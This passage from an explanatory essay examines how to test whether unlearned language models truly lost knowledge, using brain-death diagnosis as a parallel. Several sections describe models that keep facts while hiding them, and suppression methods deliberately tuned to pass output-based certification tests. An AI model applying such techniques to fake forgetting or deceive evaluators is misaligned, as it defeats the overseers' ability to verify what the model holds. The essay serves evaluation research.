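The high scores may reflect information that the intervention supplied rather than information the unlearned models still held, because the inserted values came from the original model's response to the same picture. The intervention most directly tests whether the later layers can still turn bird features into the answer "bird". EU-K's score of 0% has a similar problem. If the layers it reset come after the point of insertion, they may never have learned to respond to those features, whatever the earlier layers contain.

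A useful control would be a model whose pretraining also excluded the class. Another would be to try the same change on pictures of other things, since the restoration results cover only pictures of the forgotten class. Jang and colleagues also warn that sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights.

### A signal hidden by one number

A test on inputs that lack the target exposed a false recovery in a much smaller experiment. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (*Hidden, Not Deleted*, 2026) used networks that compress 16 inputs into four numbers and try to reconstruct the inputs from them. Two of the inputs, A and B, push those four numbers in exactly opposite directions. The researchers kept the first half of the network fixed while training the output for B to stay near zero, so they knew the four numbers still carried a signal from B.

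Each output adds a fixed number, called a bias, to its score and gives zero if the total is negative. Suppose the score for B is 0.3 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.5, the totals are −0.2 and −0.4, so the output is zero both times. Raising the bias to −0.1 gives 0.2 and 0, so the output again differs between the two cases.

Samanta and colleagues did this in 100 networks by restoring the bias saved before the suppression. They measured the chance that a network's output was higher for a random input with B than for one without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and restoring the bias raised the chance from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was only partial, since at a false-alarm rate of about 1% the networks detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

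They also tried dropping the minus sign from negative totals. In the example above, this turns −0.2 and −0.4 into 0.2 and 0.4. The output for B rises, but more so when B is absent. The measure fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing. Anyone who had tested only inputs containing B would have seen a stronger output and thought the ability had returned.

When the researchers let the first half of the network change too, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible classifier, which combines many small decision trees, still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before the suppression, so the linear probe's low score did not mean the information was gone. But the remaining signal was faint, and adding a little noise to the four numbers lowered the flexible classifier's score to 0.502.

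Training only the other 15 outputs was enough to weaken B in this way, because B's signal had been interfering with them. But in language models, fine-tuning on retained material has often brought forgotten answers back. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that large models follow the same pattern as their small networks. Their repair also requires the saved bias, which an outsider might not have.

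### The geometry of what a model knows

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a sign of knowledge that can be detected without a copy of the original model or a trained probe. They ran each question through a model twice, the second time with the names replaced, so that "Harry Potter" became "Alex Ryden" and "Hogwarts" became "Crystal Academy". Subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves roughly what the real names contribute. They hypothesized that these differences point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

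To measure this, they divided the questions into ten batches and found the average direction of the differences in each. If $d_b$ is that direction for batch $b$, scaled to length 1, the scatter is the average squared distance over all 45 pairs of batches:

$$S=\frac{1}{45}\sum_{b<c}\lVert d_b-d_c\rVert^2.$$

The scatter is 0 if all the directions agree and 2 if they are at right angles. Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about the fictional authors in TOFU, whom no model could have known. The scatter was higher for the fictional authors in all ten language models, by an average of 1.2.

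The separation is less reliable than it looks. The researchers used the layer where the two sets of questions differed most, which exaggerates the difference. They reported a gap of 18.9 standard deviations, but in reruns on nine models it was between 0.2 and 3.0, depending on the settings. At layer 18 of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the scatter was nearly the same for Harry Potter (1.12) and the fictional authors (1.15).

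The Harry Potter questions also all concern one fictional world, while the others come from a set about 200 unrelated fictional authors. Directions might scatter just as much for 200 real authors whom the model knows well. Adding questions about Star Wars, as Peleg and colleagues did, doesn't solve this because they also concern a single world. A better test would put the same questions to a model that had learned about the fictional authors and to one that hadn't.

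Peleg and colleagues also tested whether scatter predicts how easily forgotten knowledge comes back. They applied five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to three models and three subjects. Greater scatter correlated with less recovery when they put examples in the prompt (−0.51), but by a related measure it correlated with more recovery when they pushed the activations towards the forgotten subject (+0.48). A developer therefore couldn't tell from high scatter whether the knowledge would be hard to recover. The examples also never raised an unlearned model's score by more than two questions out of 25, so there was little recovery from prompting to predict.

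In one result, the model may have kept information that it can't use. After gradient ascent, the scatter for Harry Potter in Llama-3-8B was 0.53, close to the original model's 0.59, which suggests that the knowledge was intact. Yet neither pushing the activations nor adding an optimized string to the prompt recovered any answers. Alternatively, the attacks may have been too weak. Peleg and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning, which might have made the information usable again.

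### Adding an internal test to a relearning test

Information that the model can't use still matters if it lets the model relearn faster than a reference model that was never taught it, but a probe alone can't show whether it does. If a probe finds the forgotten birth cities in the unlearned model but not in the reference, the developer has good reason to withhold the certificate and try a stronger relearning test. If the probe finds nothing, the developer should try a more flexible one and check that the same method can still read facts about people in the retain set.

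A probe and a relearning test may also share a weakness. The probe is trained on people in the retain set, so it works on Orrell only if the model stores the forgotten cities in a similar form. An unlearning method that hid each fact in a different way could defeat both tests, so passing both would be little stronger evidence than passing one. Developers can estimate how often both tests are wrong about the same model by running them on models they know to have kept or lost the facts.

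The US rule on sedation suggests when an internal test is worth adding. If a relearning test was inconclusive because the fine-tuning was too weak, the developer can repeat it with more training, just as a doctor can wait for a drug to clear. An internal test is most useful when no amount of training separates a suppressed model from the reference, as may happen with multiplication. That problem is more like blood chemistry that doctors can't correct.

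## Checking the tests on models whose state is known

To measure how often a test is wrong, an evaluator needs cases where the right answer is already known. Doctors have no such cases for brain death, because they have nothing more reliable than the examination to check it against. Chassé, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Computed Tomography Perfusion and Angiography for Death by Neurologic Criteria*, scanned 282 patients with devastating brain injuries in 15 Canadian intensive care units, usually within two hours before a full examination. The examination found 204 brain-dead and 78 alive. A scan of blood flow in the brainstem indicated death in 201 of the 204, but also in 20 of the 78. None of the scans reached the researchers' target of more than 98% accuracy in both groups.

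These figures measure agreement with the examination. If a scan and the examination disagree, either could be wrong. Chassé and colleagues call the ideal standard, proof that all brain function has stopped, "currently unachievable". They also had to leave out patients whose examination was confounded, for example by sedatives, so the study can't show how well scans work in the patients for whom doctors most need them.

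A developer can build the missing cases from three copies of a model. The first is trained on some invented facts, the second is not trained on them, and the third is trained on them and then has them suppressed in a known way. If a test can't distinguish the third copy from the second, it can't certify removal.

### Taught and untaught models

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built the first two kinds in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on facts about some of TOFU's fictional authors, in formats such as biographies and reworded questions, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. They then checked how well 12 measures of unlearning separated the two groups.

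They scored each measure by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. For scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$ in the first group and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ in the second,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>t_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=t_j]\right),$$

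where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If three taught models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three untaught ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the taught model wins seven of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 0.78. A value near 0.5 means that the measure can't separate the groups. A value near 0 means that it separates them well, but with the first group scoring lower.

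Measures that use only the model's outputs did well. Extraction strength reached 0.92, and comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers reached 0.95. But a taught model is an easy case because nothing stops it from answering. A test that distinguishes awake people from dead people might still fail on sedated patients, and neither group of models included the equivalent, a model that has the knowledge but is kept from answering.

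The same gap affects a later study that used this approach to grade 20 measures. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, ran the original model on a question but replaced the activations at one layer with those of the unlearned model. If the original model's later layers can still produce the answer, the inserted activations must carry enough information for it. For layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated

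$$E_\ell=\min\!\left(1,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}}}\right)\right),$$

where $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$ is how far the answer's log-probability falls when the activations come from the unlearned model, and $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ is how far it falls when they come from a never-taught reference. A ratio of 0 means the information is intact at that layer, and 1 means it has gone to the same extent as in the reference. The average over the layers that matter had an AUROC of 0.971, the best of the 20. The logit lens had 0.927. A general measure of how similar two models' activations are had only 0.648.

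In a model trained to reply that it didn't know, the answer "historical fiction" was 80% erased by the logit lens but only 21% erased by Lee and colleagues' new measure. They argue that unlearning had shifted the activations into a form that the lens could no longer decode. That is plausible, but nobody knew the model's true state, so the example can't prove which measure was right.

### A model with frozen lower layers

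Kaleem added suppressed models to the comparison. The experiment used 156 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities whose names are single tokens. The forget set had 48 people and the retain set had 60. The other 48 served as controls, and no model learned about them. The models were GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters in 12 layers, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 596 million in 28 layers.

The taught version of each model trained on the first 108 people until it got almost every city right. The never-taught reference started from the same base model and trained for the same number of passes, but only on the 60 people in the retain set. Three copies of this reference, trained with different random seeds, gave the right city for 2–6% of the people in the forget set, no better than guessing.

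The suppressed models are the ones described earlier, whose frozen lower layers still encode the facts. Kaleem froze the first 11 or 9 layers of GPT-2 and the first 27 or 21 of Qwen3, then applied NPO to the remaining layers.

A badly damaged model would be easy to tell from a healthy reference for reasons unrelated to forgetting. The comparison therefore used the first saved copy of each model that got at most 15% of the forget set right and stayed within the limits on general damage described earlier. The suppressed models met these conditions easily, but models trained with methods that changed the whole model met them less reliably. On GPT-2, two of three NPO runs qualified and RMU never did. On Qwen3, RMU barely qualified at step 1,000, beyond the 600 steps originally planned. One of the three NPO runs on Qwen3 met the original limit of a 20% rise in perplexity, and all three qualified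 when Kaleem relaxed that limit to 35%.

Each test gave every person in the forget set a score, and AUROC compared a model's 48 scores with the reference's 48. Comparing the reference copies with each other shows how much difference chance can produce. These comparisons gave AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.56 on GPT-2 and a similar range for most tests on Qwen3.

The models' answers barely separated the suppressed models from the reference (0.51–0.58), while linear probes, the logit lens and relearning scored between 0.65 and 1.00. The table shows results for Qwen3 only, except in the relearning range for suppressed models and the last row, which also cover GPT-2.

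| Test | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens in the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the right city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

AUROC shows how reliably a test separates two models, but not how much of the knowledge remains. For that, Kaleem calculated a normalized position,

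$$\text{position}=\frac{\bar d(M)-\bar d(M_{\text{absent}})}{\bar d(M_{\text{present}})-\bar d(M_{\text{absent}})},$$

where $\bar d$ is a model's average score on a test. The never-taught reference is at 0 and the taught model at 1. If a probe finds the right city for 90% of people in the taught model, 10% in the reference and 30% in an unlearned model, the unlearned model is at 0.25.

Three quarters of the way through Qwen3, probes gave scores of 0.01 to 0.11 for NPO and 0.00 for RMU, which suggests that both methods had removed the facts. But relearning gave scores of 0.70 to 0.84 for NPO and 3.2 for RMU, which suggests that the facts remained. A score above 1 doesn't mean that a model holds more of the facts than the taught model, because the scale is unstable when its two ends are close together. They were probably close here because the taught model had already learned the answers and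 had little to gain from relearning.

A model that relearns the facts faster than the reference has kept something of them, so it does not meet the definition of removal used so far. Kaleem suggests that its weights may still be close to those that stored the facts, even if a linear probe can no longer read the facts from its activations. A developer who stops unlearning when a probe's accuracy falls to chance could therefore stop too early.

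The evidence is much stronger for RMU than for NPO. On Qwen3, NPO's relearning scores of 0.58–0.61 barely exceed 0.58, a score that counted as a failure to distinguish models by their answers. But AUROC can understate a difference. If each person counted as right or wrong, it would equal $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two models' accuracies, so a value of 0.60 would mean a lead of 20 percentage points. NPO's scores on GPT-2, 0.61 and 0.69, also suggest retention. However, Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one copy of the reference, so it isn't clear how much two never-taught models would differ.

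Known cases can also expose a bad test. An unpublished version of the study treated a change as specific to the forget set if activations for the people in it moved at least 1.5 times as far as activations for the controls. Kaleem tried this rule on a mathematical procedure that removes all the information a linear probe can use. On GPT-2, the procedure failed at every layer, with ratios of 1.08–1.40. On Qwen3, the last layer of a suppressed model passed, even though the other 27 layers hadn't changed at all. The distance activations move is evidently a poor guide to whether they still carry the fact.

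### Over-suppression

A model that never learned where Tamsin Orrell was born has no reason to treat Lisbon as an especially unlikely answer. An unlearned model might, because its training pushed that answer down. This is over-suppression: a forgotten answer becomes far less likely than it is in a model that never learned it. *FaLW* (2026) defines it for classifiers as

$$p_{\text{unl}}(c\mid x)<p_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)-\tau,$$

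where the two probabilities are those that the unlearned and retrained models give to the right class $c$ for input $x$, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. A method that uses only the forget set has no proper stopping point, because nothing in that data reveals $p_{\text{ref}}$.

Kaleem measured the gap in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. The GPT-2 reference gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about 1 in 8,000. That is already low, presumably because it was trained to name some city confidently even for a stranger. The two NPO models averaged −33 and −36. Even the model at −33 made the right city about 20 billion times less likely than the reference did.

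Some of this fall is general damage. The control people reveal how much, since neither model learned about them. The total gap is the sum of the gap for the controls and the extra gap for the forget set:

| Model | General damage (nats) | Specific to the forget set (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, suppressed, 11 layers frozen | −14.1 | −22.7 | −36.8 |
| GPT-2, NPO, first seed | −15.9 | −7.8 | −23.7 |
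| Qwen3, suppressed, 27 layers frozen, first seed | −20.6 | −38.8 | −59.4 |
| Qwen3, NPO, mildest of three seeds | −10.0 | −13.2 | −23.2 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −1.2 | −6.7 | −7.8 |

The part specific to the forget set was clearly below zero in every unlearned model. The test takes little compute, since it needs only output probabilities and a matched reference, and it flagged models that the probes had cleared. However, it flagged every unlearned model, so it can't show which ones still hold the fact in usable form. The result also covers only two unlearning methods, because the suppressed models were made with NPO.

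Other work suggests that the problem is common. Dorna and colleagues scored gradient difference at 0.97 and the retrained model at 0.31, where a higher score means less remaining knowledge. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a model's behavior and activations. Lee and colleagues' measure would miss over-suppression because it caps the erasure ratio at 1.

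Over-suppression does little harm if the developer claims only to have removed a dangerous skill, but it can't be ignored when the target is private data, because it leaks the data. For example, if the model treats one city as suspiciously unlikely, that reveals the city is the answer.

### Forgetting that doesn't carry over to new wordings

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, checked their tests on a wider range of models. They trained nine models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, using five random seeds each, which gave 45 combinations they call cells. In each cell, a model learned four invented facts to be forgotten later and four to be kept. The reference model went through the same training without the facts to be forgotten. They then applied several unlearning methods at different strengths, producing 820 candidate models.

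Researchers often judge unlearning by how closely a model matches the reference on the wordings used in training. Candidates that looked adequate by this standard still retained the facts. On new wordings, their loss was 2.82 nats lower than it would have been for facts they had never learned, which makes the right answer about 17 times as likely. This is evidence of under-suppression, although Kaleem cites it as further evidence of over-suppression. Yang and Yeung did find over-suppression elsewhere, as gradient ascent and NPO often raised the loss on forgotten facts far beyond the reference's level.

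To detect knowledge that survives in other wordings, they designed a screen that doesn't need the never-taught reference. For each fact $i$, it measures

$$\Delta_i=L_C(i)-L_{\text{base}}(i),$$

where $L_C$ is the candidate's loss on new wordings and $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of the model from before it learned any of the facts. The screen calculates this for the forgotten facts and for comparable invented facts that no model ever learned. General damage should raise both sets of numbers. If the loss has fallen by 3 nats for the forgotten facts but risen by 0.5 for the others, the candidate still knows something, and the screen rejects it.

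Yang and Yeung ran the final check on wordings they had set aside from the start. The screen rejected the taught model in all 45 cells and accepted the never-taught reference in 44. It rejected 77–87% of candidates from methods that train on a loss, including gradient ascent and NPO. Methods that edited the weights more directly were better at extending the forgetting to new wordings, but they damaged the model's knowledge of facts it was supposed to keep.

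### How many facts the test needs

An earlier version of the screen couldn't have rejected anything because it compared the four forgotten facts with only four never-learned ones. With so few facts, even the most extreme result could easily be luck.

The screen ranks all the facts by $\Delta_i$ and checks whether the forgotten ones are too low in the ranking. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ comparison facts, the most extreme result puts every forgotten fact below every comparison fact. If the candidate has truly forgotten, each way of placing the $m$ facts in the ranking is equally likely, so this happens by chance with probability

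$$p_{\min}=\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}.$$

No result can have a smaller $p$-value. The researchers also tested up to 20 candidates in each cell, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one will look bad by luck. To keep the overall risk of a false rejection at $\alpha=0.05$, the most extreme of $K$ candidates needs a $p$-value of at most $\alpha/K$. The screen can therefore reject a candidate only if

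$$\binom{m+n}{m}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

With 20 candidates, the right side is 400. Four forgotten and four comparison facts give $\binom{8}{4}=70$, which is too few even if the candidate remembers everything. Four forgotten and 16 comparison facts give $\binom{20}{4}=4{,}845$, which is well above 400. The first design rejected none of the 820 candidates, and the second rejected 498.

Eight comparison facts would have been enough, since $\binom{12}{4}=495$. The evaluator can add comparison facts just by asking more questions, whereas adding forgotten facts would change the training. Meeting the condition makes a rejection possible but doesn't guarantee that the screen will detect a small amount of remaining knowledge.

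A screen with too few comparison facts is like an apnea test that never raises carbon dioxide far enough. With four comparison facts, all 820 candidates would have passed, and a developer could have taken that as evidence of removal. Passing the stronger screen doesn't prove removal either. Only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed it were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent.

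### Thresholds that the reference fails

Yang and Yeung originally combined the screen with two fixed thresholds. A candidate's average loss on the retained facts had to be at most 0.5 nats. It also had to pass a "round trip": after being retaught the forgotten facts, it had to be within 0.5 nats of the original taught model on other text. Only three of the 820 candidates passed everything, which could easily have suggested that every unlearning method was bad.

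The researchers then ran the same tests on the never-taught reference, which passed in only one of the 45 cells. The thresholds were the problem. Even the taught model, which had learned the retained facts and unlearned nothing, met the loss threshold in only four cells. It also failed its own round trip in 31, mostly because the extra training changed it. Shorter retraining caused less drift, and three of the five model families then stayed within 0.5 nats.

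Unlike doctors, who can't check their limits, such as those for sodium, on patients whose status is independently known, model evaluators can and should check their thresholds on models whose state is known. If a certificate requires a threshold that a model that was never taught the capability would fail, running the test on such a model will reveal the mistake.

A single reference isn't enough, because two models that never learned a fact can still assign it different probabilities. Yang and Yeung measured this replication noise by retraining the reference three times for one model in each family. The gap that 90% of facts stayed within ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. At 2.92 nats, one reference assigns an answer about 18 times the probability that another does, although neither learned it.

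Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used ten retrained image classifiers to establish the normal range, and tested an eleventh to check that it would count as normal. They compared each unlearned model's activations with those of the ten classifiers, and repeated the comparison on 10,000 random resamplings of the ten. They reported a difference if the result fell outside the normal range at least 95% of the time, no difference if it did so at most 5% of the time, and an inconclusive result otherwise.

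Several methods that cut accuracy on the forgotten class to zero still left activations unlike those of the retrained models. The eleventh classifier averaged 0.80 on a similarity scale, while one of these methods scored 0.60 and another 0.09. But this general similarity measure did badly in Lee and colleagues' comparison of language models, and a low score is evidence only that a model differs from a retrained one, which doesn't establish that it can still recognize the class.

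### Certifying relative to the reference

Yang and Yeung next replaced the fixed thresholds with relative ones. A candidate still had to pass the screen, but its loss on the forgotten facts had to be close to the reference's, and its retained knowledge and round trip could be only slightly worse than the taught model's. They set the tolerances using each family's replication noise.

This recalibrated test certified 38 of the 820 candidates, in 15 of the 45 cells. The candidates it selected were an average of 0.80 nats from the reference on the forgotten facts, compared with 5.17 for those selected by the usual criterion in the same cells. The researchers admit that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the recalibrated test selects for this closeness.

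A more serious problem with letting noise determine the tolerance is that a family with unreliable references becomes easier to certify. Qwen models had the noisiest references and supplied 29 of the 38 certified candidates. When the researchers applied the smallest family's tolerance of 0.82 nats to every model, only four candidates passed, in four cells. Noise ought to make an evaluator less sure, so returning "undetermined" would be safer when the references disagree too much.

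### Deliberate suppression

The recalibrated test also had no relearning component, so it relied mainly on the candidates' outputs. To see whether a suppressed model could pass such tests, the researchers left the taught model's knowledge intact and subtracted 10 from the score it gave to each token of a forgotten answer. The screen alone accepted this model in 28 of the 45 cells, because it rejects only models that show too much knowledge. Also requiring the loss to be close to the reference's rejected the model in most of these cells, but in 12 it passed every output-based test.

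The suppressed model passed because the penalty happened to be the right size. Suppose the model originally gives a one-token answer a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Subtracting 10 from the answer's logit multiplies the odds by $e^{-10}$, which raises the loss from about 0.1 to 7.8 nats. If the reference's loss is 7.5, the suppressed model looks almost the same as one that never learned the fact. If the reference's loss were 4, it would look over-suppressed. A fixed penalty passed in about a quarter of the cells by luck, so someone who knew the reference's loss could presumably choose a penalty that passed much more often.

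A second kind of suppression sent any question that named a forgotten subject to the base model, and all other questions to the taught one. On the forgotten facts, this combination behaved exactly like a model that had never learned them. The screen still rejected it in 35 cells because the taught model happened to have drifted slightly on the never-learned facts, while the base model had not. In the other ten cells, the screen failed to detect the suppression.

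Yang and Yeung conclude that output-based tests can help developers choose between models produced by ordinary methods, but can't protect against someone who is trying to pass them. They expect that the model with the penalty would relearn the facts immediately. An evaluator who controls the weights should therefore never rely on outputs alone.

### Larger models and other kinds of hiding

A good result on known cases applies most directly to models like the ones in the experiment. In Kaleem's suppressed models, the activations in the lower layers were unchanged, which is about the easiest kind of suppression for a probe or logit lens to detect. The high scores for those tests may therefore overstate how well they work on other models. NPO and RMU seem to have altered the activations but left something else behind, and the probes missed it. Evaluators need several kinds of suppressed models,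 including some in which probes fail to detect the knowledge and some that resist relearning.

The facts were also artificial and newly learned. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied identical unlearning to one of the datasets, a collection of refusals to unsafe requests. In Llama 8B, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of those refusals by 14.9 nats if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last.

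An unlearning method that uses only the forget set can't reliably match a retrained model, because its result also depends on the model's training history. Yu and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model, where two models trained in different orders diverge exponentially during gradient ascent. Their experiments don't cover methods that also use retained data. Still, a test that works on facts a model has just learned may not work as well on knowledge from early in its training.

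It is also uncertain how model size affects the measure. Lee and colleagues tried it on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had missed different shares of the forget set. A model that had missed half of the set scored 0.50 at the smallest size and 0.46 at the largest, so the score barely changed. That is encouraging, but the leading models are far larger, and their developers will rarely have a reference.

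Without a reference, Lee and colleagues could still rank 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as with one (a rank correlation of 0.994). But they no longer had a fixed point for how a model never taught the material would perform, so a developer could tell which model had forgotten most but not whether any had forgotten enough.

Yang and Yeung's screen uses never-learned facts instead of a retrained reference, but this works only if the model can't infer the forgotten facts from what it keeps. When they tried it on TOFU, the retrained reference had a loss of about 0.5–2 nats on the forgotten questions, compared with about 8 on new questions, because it could guess much of each forgotten answer from the style of the other answers. The screen therefore rejected every candidate, including any that matched the reference perfectly. Hazardous biology would probably cause the same problem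 because it overlaps heavily with ordinary biology.

Checking the tests should be affordable even for a very large model. A developer could fine-tune one copy on invented facts, fine-tune a second on similar material without them, and teach a third the facts before suppressing them. The second copy is a true reference for a model that never learned the facts, and making it takes a short fine-tuning run instead of a full retraining. If a probe or relearning test fails to find the suppressed facts, the developer shouldn't trust it to find suppressed biology in the same model. Finding them would be weaker evidence that the test works for biology, since a handful of planted facts is much easier to isolate than a subject learned from thousands of documents.

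## How often certified loss has proved wrong

Doctors have no better test to check the brain-death examination against, but they can look for patients who regained some function after the declaration. *Evidence-based guideline update* (Wijdicks, Varelas and colleagues, 2010), written for the American Academy of Neurology, searched two medical databases for English-language studies of adults published between January 1996 and May 2009. It found no report of anyone recovering neurologic function after doctors diagnosed brain death under the Academy's 1995 criteria.

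The search did find nine studies of conditions that imitate brain death, such as baclofen overdose, but doctors had not completed a full brain-death examination in any of them. Wijdicks and colleagues concluded only that published reports had not invalidated the criteria, and they gave that conclusion the same evidence grade as the questions they could not answer for lack of data.

*Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice* quotes a consultant who made a different claim to an English court, that "no patient has ever regained consciousness or awareness" after brainstem death. A single breath would refute the 2010 claim but not this one, which covers only consciousness and awareness.

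### Breaths and reflexes that returned

The most direct challenge to the 2010 claim came a year later, when Webb and Samuels described a 55-year-old man whose doctors had cooled him after a cardiac arrest. Joffe and colleagues, who list seven reported reversals, say that he met all the criteria at hours 72 and 78 and that an EEG showed no brain activity. At hour 98, in the operating room, he coughed, reacted to a touch on the cornea and breathed on his own. A scan at about hour 200 showed no blood flow to his brain, so the recovery probably lasted no more than four days.

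The cooling is the most obvious possible confounder. His temperature was below 35°C until hour 55, so the current US wait of 24 hours after rewarming would have ruled out testing before hour 79. The 2010 guidance warned that cooling can slow the breakdown of drugs but did not require this wait. *False-Positive Diagnosis of Brain Death Following the Pediatric Guidelines* (Shewmon, 2017) reports that those who wrote the guideline disputed the case and that Webb and Samuels defended it. The case looks like a real failure of the criteria then in force. The current wait might not have prevented it. He still met the criteria at hour 78 and nobody reported any recovery until hour 98, so a test at hour 79 could have given the same wrong result.

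*A 10-month-old infant with reversible findings of brain death* (Joffe and three colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier case. The boy had been under water in a bathtub and needed 37 minutes of resuscitation. He met the Canadian criteria for brain death 42 hours after the accident but started breathing 15 hours later. He had received two sedatives, phenobarbital and midazolam, until five hours before the examination. Five hours is less than two half-lives of midazolam at the usual adult rate.

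Wijdicks dismisses the reported recoveries in infants because each report has serious flaws, such as confounders or an incomplete examination. The group that drafted the 2011 US guideline for children replied differently, saying that its rules required a second examination and the Canadian ones did not. But according to the case report, a second examination within hours of the first would probably have confirmed brain death. Shewmon points out that the US rules allowed one after 12 hours. If doctors had done it between hours 12 and 15, the boy in the case report would probably have met the US criteria too.

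In Shewmon's own case, a slow-moving car had run over a two-year-old boy. Shewmon examined him about 26 hours after doctors had stopped his painkiller and paralyzing drug, and found only spinal reflexes. Another doctor found the same 21 hours later. An apnea test was too dangerous at first because the boy's heart rate plummeted after 20 seconds off the ventilator, so doctors ordered a scan, which showed no blood flow in the brain. They later tried the apnea test but had to stop after two and a half minutes because his oxygen level fell. His carbon dioxide had risen from 41.9 to 57.9 mm Hg, just short of the target, but the guideline allowed doctors to settle the diagnosis with the scan.

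His parents declined organ donation, and staff disconnected the ventilator. A few minutes later he took three or four slow breaths. The doctor reconnected him and withdrew the declaration of death. Two hours later the family ended treatment because his prognosis was so poor, and this time he did not breathe.

One possible explanation is that the scan used a tracer that does not enter brain tissue and can miss very low blood flow. But a tracer that does enter brain tissue may not solve the problem. Joffe and colleagues also list a 59-year-old man with a brain hemorrhage whose scan with such a tracer showed no uptake. The next morning he coughed and took occasional breaths. His doctors had skipped the apnea test because his circulation was unstable.

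Shewmon suspects that the two-year-old breathed because he was short of oxygen. Doctors supply oxygen during an apnea test to protect the patient, but this removes one possible trigger for a breath. In an earlier case, a three-month-old did not breathe while carbon dioxide rose to 67 mm Hg, then breathed regularly after doctors withdrew life support. That fits Shewmon's explanation, but the carbon dioxide level was 86 mm Hg after several minutes of breathing, so the infant may have needed a higher level than the test reached.

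The hardest case to explain away is another three-month-old, who had two flat EEGs and two apnea tests, two days apart, in which her carbon dioxide passed 60 mm Hg without her taking a breath. She still met the other bedside criteria on days 7, 14 and 21. On day 43 she began to take two or three breaths a minute, and she did so until she died of pneumonia on day 71. The US drafters said such cases called for caution in young infants but were not reversible deficits or failures of the criteria. Shewmon objects that the deficit did reverse, which is hard to dispute. The case doesn't refute the 2010 claim, which covers only adults, but no waiting period in current use would have prevented the error.

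### Zack Dunlap

None of these reports describes a patient who regained consciousness, but Zack Dunlap did. He was 21 when he crashed an all-terrain vehicle in November 2007, and doctors declared him brain-dead about 40 hours later. *Incoherence in the Brain Death Guideline Regarding Brain Blood Flow Testing* (Nguyen and Zainer, 2025) reconstructs his case from 790 pages of his medical records.

His doctors left out two parts of the examination. They could not put ice water in his ears because one ear was leaking fluid, and they skipped the apnea test because his heart was beating too slowly. They relied instead on a scan, which the radiologist read as showing no blood flow. They had stopped his propofol, a sedative, less than an hour before the examination, although five half-lives of propofol take at least 20 hours.

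About four hours after the declaration, while staff were preparing to remove Dunlap's organs, a cousin who was a nurse scraped the sole of his foot with a closed pocket knife. Dunlap jerked the foot away. When the cousin dug a fingernail under one of Dunlap's fingernails, Dunlap moved his arm across his body. He opened his eyes on day 7, spoke on day 14 and went home on day 50. He later held a steady job and raised a family. In a television interview four months after the crash, he said he remembered hearing a doctor say he was brain-dead and feeling angry.

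Nguyen and Zainer doubt that propofol explains the mistake, because Dunlap responded to doctors nine hours after the first examination while receiving slightly more of the drug. Their argument is not very convincing, because his brain may have been in worse condition at the first examination, when the same sedation could have had a larger effect.

Their criticism of the scan is stronger. Three nuclear medicine experts reread it without knowing the outcome, and two saw faint blood flow. Nguyen and Zainer think the slow heartbeat had reduced the flow until it was almost invisible. If so, the slow heartbeat not only prevented the apnea test but also made the scan that replaced it unreliable.

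Dunlap's recovery doesn't refute the 2010 claim, because his examination was incomplete, and the current US guideline would not let doctors rely on a scan to declare death despite high levels of a sedative. But the doctors had declared a living man dead. The 2010 review counted only reports in medical journals, so it could easily miss a case known mainly from television.

### Jahi McMath

Jahi McMath's is the one contested case in which consciousness may have returned after doctors had followed the full protocol. Doctors in California declared the 13-year-old brain-dead in December 2013, after she bled following throat surgery. Her mother moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows a religious exemption from brain-death criteria. Shewmon and Salamon report in *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021) that she lived there for four and a half years, went through puberty and, according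 to witnesses and home videos, at times responded to commands. She died of abdominal complications in June 2018.

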